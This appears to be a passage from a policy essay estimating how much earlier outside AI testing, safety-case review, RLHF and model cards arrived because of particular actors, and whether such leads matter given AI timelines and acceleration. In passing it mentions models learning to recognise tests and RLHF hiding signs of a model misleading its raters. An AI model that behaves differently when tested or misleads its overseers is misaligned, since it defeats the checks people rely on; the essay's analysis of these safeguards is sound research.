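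California's SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026, but the governor's veto has so far kept that requirement out of state law. The lighter SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and a company that used none can comply by saying so.

The newest commitments in the United States are again voluntary. By October 2026, Anthropic and other companies had signed a White House accord on superintelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

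The rules may also focus on the wrong moment. METR (2026) now argues that, for misalignment, regular assessments of a whole company are more promising than testing one model at its public release. A company's staff may use a powerful model for weeks before outsiders hear of it. If METR is right, bringing release-day testing forward by a year did less good than it seemed to, and the four-company pilot of early 2026 is the arrival that matters most.

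### A range for each practice

For expert probing, the counterfactual is that OpenAI never recruits outsiders to attack its models. For the other two rows, the counterfactual is that ARC's team never forms, so METR never exists.

| Practice | Actual arrival | Shortest lead time | Longest lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts recruited to probe a model | April 2022 | None, if paid members of the public count | 15 months, if only specialists count |
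| Independent testing for dangerous abilities before release | March 2023 | None, if OpenAI's own outside experts are enough | 18 months, if Apollo is next and the UK institute is slower |
| Outside review of a safety case | October 2025 | None, if Anthropic picks another reviewer | 12 months, if nobody follows until the evaluators of October 2026 |

The shortest estimate for expert probing is based on Anthropic's second assistant paper, which appeared within a week of the DALL-E 2 system card and describes paying ordinary people to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. Work with specialists came to light later, in July 2023, when Anthropic's work with biosecurity experts and Meta's use of outside testers for Llama 2 both became public. That same month, seven companies promised the White House that independent experts would help test their systems. Security firms had been selling this kind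 of attack on ordinary software for decades, so about six months seems a fair central guess. Counting OpenAI's academic partners of 2019 would make the practice nearly three years older, but those years add little benefit because GPT-2 could do little harm.

The estimate for testing by an independent body depends mainly on Gryphon. Weighting its four months and the UK institute's 15 equally gives a central guess of nine or ten months. Such testing would almost certainly have come eventually, since by the end of 2023 governments on both sides of the Atlantic wanted it.

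The safety-case review is the hardest to estimate, because METR's team contributed to both the report and its review. Anthropic thanked the team for helping to develop its 2023 safety policy, and Bowman and colleagues wrote the pilot report as practice for obligations that the policy might later impose. Without the team, there might have been no report in October 2025 for anyone else to review. But the UK institute had been publishing work on safety cases since 2024 and could have reviewed one. Signatories of the European code also have to send regulators a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and the regulators gained the power to enforce this in August 2026, nine months after METR's review. The team therefore seems more likely to have brought the review forward by a few months than by a full year. The upper figure is less certain than the others in the table, because the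 companies that invited evaluators in October 2026 had a year of METR's reviews to learn from, and without those they might not have done so yet.

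## Whether a few months matter before more capable systems arrive

Most of the central guesses for how much earlier RLHF, model cards and outside testing arrived fall between three and ten months. Someone who fears a catastrophe from more capable AI could consider such a lead vital, because a safeguard that arrives a week after the dangerous system may be too late. They could also consider it trivial, because the dangerous system probably won't arrive in those particular months. Or they could worry that the lead did harm, because a safeguard that makes AI more useful may also make the dangerous system arrive sooner.

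### When the deadline falls inside the lead

Call the date on which a dangerous system arrives the deadline, D. Suppose the safeguard protects people if it is in place by then and does nothing if it comes later. If D falls before T1, the safeguard is too late even with the actor's work. If D falls after T0, it would have been in time anyway. The actor makes a difference only if the deadline falls inside the lead:

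Chance that the lead matters = P(T1 < D ≤ T0)

If D is equally likely to fall in any month of the next five years, the chance that it falls within a six-month lead starting now is 6 ÷ 60 = 10%. If the range is 20 years instead, the chance is 6 ÷ 240 = 2.5%.

Even a small chance that a few months matter can make an earlier safeguard very valuable. Suppose a dangerous system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the safeguard lowers this to 9% (the numbers are invented). If there is a 10% chance that the extra months matter, the early arrival lowers the risk by an average of 0.1 percentage points, which in a population of eight billion means eight million fewer expected deaths. The benefit depends on the safeguard as much as on how early it arrives. Outside testing for dangerous abilities might plausibly lower the risk by a percentage point, but a model card that lists unsuitable uses almost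 certainly doesn't.

The chance of making a difference is higher if there is some chance that no one else would have produced the safeguard, because in that case the actor makes a difference whenever the deadline falls. If the chance that no one else would have produced it within the five years is 10%, the total chance of making a difference is 10% + 90% × 10% = 19%.

How widely to spread D depends on timelines, which are forecasts of when AI systems will reach a given level of capability. Timelines in 2026 vary enormously, and those of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are among the shortest. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI that outperforms a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody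 deliberately slows development much. The update came out on 10 November 2026, nearly 14 months before the start of 2028. If the 35–65% is spread evenly over those months, a six-month lead within them has a 15–28% chance of containing the deadline.

Toby Ord's timeline is near the long end of forecasts. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18* gives his 80% range for AI with transformative effects as three to 100 years. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he says it is likely a decade away. If half of the remaining 20% falls before the three-year mark, there is a 10% chance that such AI arrives in the next 36 months. If that chance is spread evenly, a six-month lead starting now covers a sixth of it, or about 1.7%.

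| Forecast | Chance that the deadline falls inside a six-month lead starting now |
|---|---|
| Even spread over 20 years | 2.5% |
| Even spread over five years | 10% |
| Ord's range | 1.7% |
| Lifland and colleagues' range for all white-collar work | 15–28% |
| Equal weight on the last two forecasts | 8–15% |

These milestones only approximate when AI becomes dangerous. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make even the automated researcher safe, which would put the deadline earlier than the table assumes. But AI could also transform the economy without ever becoming the kind of system that causes a disaster.

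Forecasts that more capable systems will arrive soon also change a lot. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had become only slightly shorter and that its original forecasting method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what length of task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers. In November, METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the group's most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance, so it is not a strong guide to 2027.

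A six-month lead still matters even when one forecaster's estimate can move by 18 months in a single quarter, because the actor makes the safeguard arrive six months earlier whatever the true deadline, D, turns out to be. Uncertainty about D spreads the probability of the deadline over more months, so each month of lead counts for less, but the figures in the table already include this effect.

A safeguard that comes a little late may still help. Suppose that from D onwards, every month without the safeguard carries a 2% chance of disaster. A six-month lead that falls entirely after D then prevents a disaster with probability 1 − 0.98^6, or about 11%. Under this assumption, the benefit builds up month by month, as it does with ordinary harms, and a lead is worth most to people who think the dangerous period has already begun.

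Judging a lead that has already ended doesn't require a forecast. On the longest estimates, the leads for RLHF in a public assistant and for independent testing both ended in September 2024, and the lead for model cards as an industry norm ended in August 2025. No AI system had caused a catastrophe by those dates, so the deadline did not fall within any of these leads. The people responsible may still have made good bets, because nobody could be sure in 2022 that this would be the case. But unless one of these safeguards would still be missing today without the early work, that work can help with a future deadline only indirectly, by making later safeguards arrive sooner or work better.

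### What six months of AI progress amounts to

Calendar time may be the wrong unit, since developers have to protect people from models and models improve at varying speeds. METR tracks progress with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months. Over a lead of L months, it therefore grows by a factor of:

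2^(L ÷ 3.6)

Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Another six months at this pace would multiply that by 3.2, to about 86 hours, or two working weeks.

METR's 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had found that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the length grows only 1.8-fold in six months and takes nearly a year to grow 3.2-fold. METR's study of Anthropic, which uses different data, gives a similar ratio between recent and earlier rates of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the study as finding that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop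 better AI systems.) Six months now would therefore bring as much progress as eight to 18 months did in that earlier period.

A developer who gets a safeguard six months early can therefore try it on models with less than a third of the time horizon of those available six months later. If the safeguard has a flaw, she is more likely to find it while the models are too weak to do much damage.

Faster progress also makes a given lead more likely to contain the deadline. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon somewhere between 27 hours and 27,000 hours (about 13 years of full-time work), and is equally likely to do so during each of the roughly ten doublings in that range. If each doubling takes seven months, all ten take 70 months, and a six-month lead has a 9% chance of containing the deadline. If each takes 3.6 months, all ten take 36 months, and the chance is 17%.

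That calculation keeps the lead at six months, which may be wrong. If AI also helps safety researchers work twice as fast, the rival who would have been six months behind is only three months behind, and the chance falls back to 8%. So whether faster AI progress makes an early safeguard more valuable depends on whether it also speeds up the safeguard's other potential inventors. It probably speeds up inventors who write code more than it speeds up legislators.

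Faster progress also shortens the useful life of safeguards. For example, a test that stops working once models reach ten times their present horizon, perhaps because they learn to recognise it, would remain useful for 23 months at the older rate and 12 at the newer rate. A six-month delay would use up about a quarter of that time in the first case and half in the second.

The 3.2-fold figure holds up fairly well to statistical checks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, reports that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change either way would put six months of growth between 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold. The horizons are much less certain. If METR's estimates of human task times are off by as much as individual people differ, the horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This error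 cancels out when one horizon is divided by another, provided it is the same at both dates. It might differ if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. The best models passed through most of the flat range between 2023 and late 2024, the years of ARC's lead in independent testing, so the trend in time horizons probably exaggerates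 how much harder models became to control during that lead. Today's models are well past the flat range, but Fithian's results may be a poor guide to tasks that take people weeks.

Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio wouldn't affect the growth rate, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. For most office work, then, the horizon probably grows less than 3.2-fold in six months.

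Dangerous abilities may resemble the benchmark tasks more than office work does. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the measured acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train on the results, and warns that progress in other skills may not have sped up. But two of the abilities that outside testers worry about most, breaking into computers and automating AI research, consist largely of programming with checkable results. For those, the 3.2-fold figure seems a reasonable guess.

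### The head start on the next problem

Christiano thinks researchers struggle to make progress on harder problems until they have built the basic solution, so building it early lets everything after it come early too. This was his main reason for doing RLHF early, rather than the possibility of a catastrophe in the months gained.

He gives several reasons. Researchers who suspect that training on human ratings will eventually fail can learn more about how by building such a system and watching it than by arguing. It's also hard to interest others in a speculative flaw of a method nobody has used, particularly while models are misbehaving in more obvious ways. Many of the more ambitious proposals, such as debate, reuse parts of RLHF. In debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer she couldn't check alone. People who build the basic version also gain practical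 skills they can use on later methods, even very different ones.

If all later work has to wait only for the basic version, finishing the first safeguard a year earlier brings each later one forward by a year too. The deadline model then gives a more favourable result. The time gained on RLHF passed without a catastrophe, but the deadline could still fall within an equally long period gained on a later safeguard.

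The best argument against this is Christiano's concession that researchers could have waited, because most follow-up methods needed larger models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could have spent those years on approaches that work at a small scale.

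How much of the head start survives depends on how much preparation the follow-up work needs before large models arrive. Suppose it needs a months of preparation on small models, then b months of work on large ones, which become available in month B. It finishes in month:

max(T + a, B) + b

T is the month in which the basic safeguard arrives. In this invented example, the actor delivers it in month 0 and a rival in month 12. Large models arrive in month 24, and the second part of the work takes 12 months.

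| Preparation on small models | Follow-up finishes with the actor | Follow-up finishes without the actor | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | month 36 | month 36 | none |
| 18 months | month 36 | month 42 | 6 months |
| 30 months | month 42 | month 54 | 12 months |

If preparation is quick, a team that starts early will finish it and then have to wait for the models. The team keeps its full head start only if the groundwork takes long enough to fill the time before the models arrive.

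RLHF's history suggests an intermediate case. The groundwork on language models was slower than Christiano expected, but OpenAI would have built much of the software anyway for GPT-2. A later team would probably have had the most trouble quickly replacing experienced people, such as Irving and the staff who left to help found Anthropic.

There were also few people to use a head start. Christiano argues that making AI progress a week faster did little harm in 2018, because little work to reduce AI risk was going on each week. If so, his case for the head start is weaker too, because an extra six months of that work wasn't a great gain unless it made the much larger effort of later years more productive.

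That is possible, because a small amount of early work can have a large effect. Ten people who establish that a method works can save a thousand people from trying it blindly later. But the same ten people might have achieved more on a problem that small models could help with, and Christiano concedes that such problems existed.

### When the danger moves too

A safeguard that comes sooner can do harm if it also brings the danger forward. Ord makes a general version of this argument about human progress. His formula for the value of shifting history earlier assumes that history ends on a fixed date, as it would if the sun burned out. Under that assumption, shifting history a year earlier means humanity gives up a year at today's level of value and gains one at the final level, which could be far better.

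But people may bring about the end themselves, for example by inventing a weapon that is easy to make and impossible to survive. Advancing all progress by a year then advances that invention too. Humanity still gives up a year at today's level, but no extra year at the end makes up for it. Ord puts the change in total value at roughly:

−(value per year now) × time gained

*On the Value of Advancing Progress*, a 2024 essay for the research organisation Forethought, compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner, but she hears one song fewer and no new ones.

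Ord does not claim that progress is bad. He says that nobody knows which kind of end to expect, and that the answer matters more than economists who praise progress have noticed. If x is the chance that the end date is fixed, the two formulas combine to give an expected gain, for each year of advancement, of:

x × (value per year at the end) − (value per year now)

If the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, any chance above 10% makes the advancement worthwhile. The argument against faster progress is therefore weaker than it first appears for someone who expects the future to be much better.

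He also allows an exception. Humanity may run some risk every year it stays at its present stage, and reaching a safer stage a year sooner would avoid that year's risk. The fossil record suggests that the risk of natural extinction is tiny, below one in 1,000 per century, or about one in 100,000 a year. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are probably much more likely. Someone who thinks advanced AI would largely remove those dangers could consistently want all AI progress to go faster, including both safeguards and hazards.

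For AI safeguards, it matters whether research advances everything or only the protective part. If a burst of research makes safeguards and dangerous systems both arrive a year early, people have no more time than before to test and fix the safeguards, and they reach the dangerous period a year sooner. If only the safeguards arrive a year early, people have an extra year to prepare. Ord calls this second kind of change differential progress. He accepts the awkward consequence that if advancing everything does harm and advancing the protective part does good, then advancing the rest must do more harm than advancing everything.

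Model cards and outside testing are mostly protective. A company may sell slightly more because its models come with good documentation or an independent review, but neither makes the models more capable. RLHF is harder to classify. Christiano says it doesn't add the kind of ability that directly creates risk, but it makes AI more useful, which attracts investment.

Ord's chapter distinguishes a permanent speed-up, which makes all later progress faster, from an advancement, which puts the world a fixed time ahead. If a speed-up was bound to happen anyway, the person who makes it happen first contributes only an advancement. For example, people began farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers made the faster pace of history begin earlier, but it would have begun without them. If Christiano is right that RLHF was going to be developed sooner or later, its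 effect on AI progress is also an advancement and should be measured as a number of weeks.

How much safety work is lost with those weeks depends on what makes safety work grow. Suppose the world did one unit of safety work a week in 2018 and will do 50 a week in the last year before the deadline (invented numbers). If safety work grows only because AI improves, bringing AI forward by a week in 2018 takes away one early week, and the world loses one unit of work but still goes through the same stages of growth. If safety work grows with the calendar, the lost week comes off the end, and the world loses 50 units.

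Christiano expects most of the useful work to happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones, which suggests that losing a week early on matters less than losing one later. For technical research he is probably right. But parliaments sit and laws take effect on fixed dates, however capable the models are by then. If AI progress speeds up by a week, legal safeguards therefore lose a week just before dangerous systems arrive, when it matters more.

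Early safeguards can also do harm without speeding anything up. Some critics of RLHF say it hides problems by training a model to stop doing things that look bad, so developers lose the warning signs of behavior that looks fine but isn't. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that it makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading the people who rate it. He also thinks that developers without RLHF would have patched over the same problems in cruder ways. His answer is convincing about research but less so about release decisions. A company whose model behaves well in every demonstration has less reason to hold it back, so a better-hidden fault could reach the public sooner.

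### Subtracting the weeks

Suppose an actor brings a safeguard forward by L weeks and the dangerous system forward by s weeks. With the actor, the interval between the two is (D − s) − T1. Without the actor, it is D − T0. The actor therefore lengthens the interval by:

[(D − s) − T1] − [D − T0] = L − s

Subtracting the acceleration s from the lead L is valid only if the interval between the safeguard's arrival and the deadline D matters. It matters in the deadline model, where the actor now makes a difference only if D falls in a window of L − s weeks. With a 26-week lead and a deadline equally likely to fall in any week of a five-year period (260 weeks), a 16-week acceleration lowers the actor's chance of making a difference from 10% to 3.8%. The subtraction is also valid if the benefit comes from having time to test the safeguard before it has to work.

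Subtracting s from L is a mistake when the benefits are unrelated to the danger. If RLHF made chatbots more polite in 2023, users gained from every month of it, even if a deadline in some later year comes sooner as a result. That gain should be counted separately from the added danger. And if RLHF offers no protection against the dangerous system, its effect on preparation is −s, whatever the value of L.

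Subject to those limits, the table uses an illustrative 26-week lead for RLHF and the speed-up figures from Christiano's dispute with Habryka. The first row uses Christiano's guess about his own work from 2017 to 2020, taken as four days. The second attributes to RLHF all of the speed-up he estimates for ChatGPT's release, which is much more than he would accept. The last two attribute to RLHF half and all of Habryka's estimate for the release. Habryka thinks RLHF accounts for at least half.

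| Speed-up figure | Weeks by which danger moves forward | Net weeks gained | Other safeguards needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, his own work | 0.6 | 25.4 | about 45 |
| Christiano, all of ChatGPT | 1–4 | 22–25 | 5.5–25 |
| Habryka, half of ChatGPT | 4–8 | 18–22 | 2.3–5.5 |
| Habryka, all of ChatGPT | 8–16 | 10–18 | 0.6–2.3 |

The net gain is positive in every row, even on Habryka's highest figure, but it counts only one safeguard. A dangerous system that arrives s weeks sooner also leaves s fewer weeks for every other safeguard people are preparing, such as better security for model weights or laws on releasing models. If there are n other safeguards of equal value and none of them arrives sooner, the total net gain is L − s − n × s. The last column gives the n at which this total is zero.

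Habryka's figures look much worse by this count. On his highest figure, one other safeguard of equal value is enough to turn the gain into a loss. On the figure for Christiano's own work, it would take about 45 such safeguards, and it would be hard to name that many as valuable as RLHF. Not all other safeguards lose time, since some technical ones advance along with AI progress. Any that arrived sooner because of RLHF's head start count as gains.

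Christiano also thinks that withholding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would have sped up abruptly once they noticed. He expects such effects to cancel most of the benefit of going slower. If three-quarters of the delay would have been lost in this way (an invented share), Habryka's figure for the speed-up falls from eight to 16 weeks to between two and four, and it takes between 5.5 and 12 other safeguards to cancel the gain. Habryka's worry about a race between Google and Microsoft is a reason for a larger figure, because a race that starts early may not slow down again.

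Giving both men the same 26-week lead is also slightly unfair. Christiano thinks good substitutes were close at hand, so he should start from a much shorter lead. Habryka thinks they weren't, so he should start from a longer one. Suppose Christiano's view implies a lead of four weeks and an acceleration of four days, while Habryka's implies a lead of 52 weeks and an acceleration of eight weeks. The net gain is then 3.4 weeks on Christiano's view and 44 on Habryka's. But the number of other safeguards needed to cancel that gain is similar, 6 for Christiano and 5.5 for Habryka, because the lead and the acceleration grow together. On these assumptions, the two could disagree about how much RLHF changed and still agree on whether it was worth doing.
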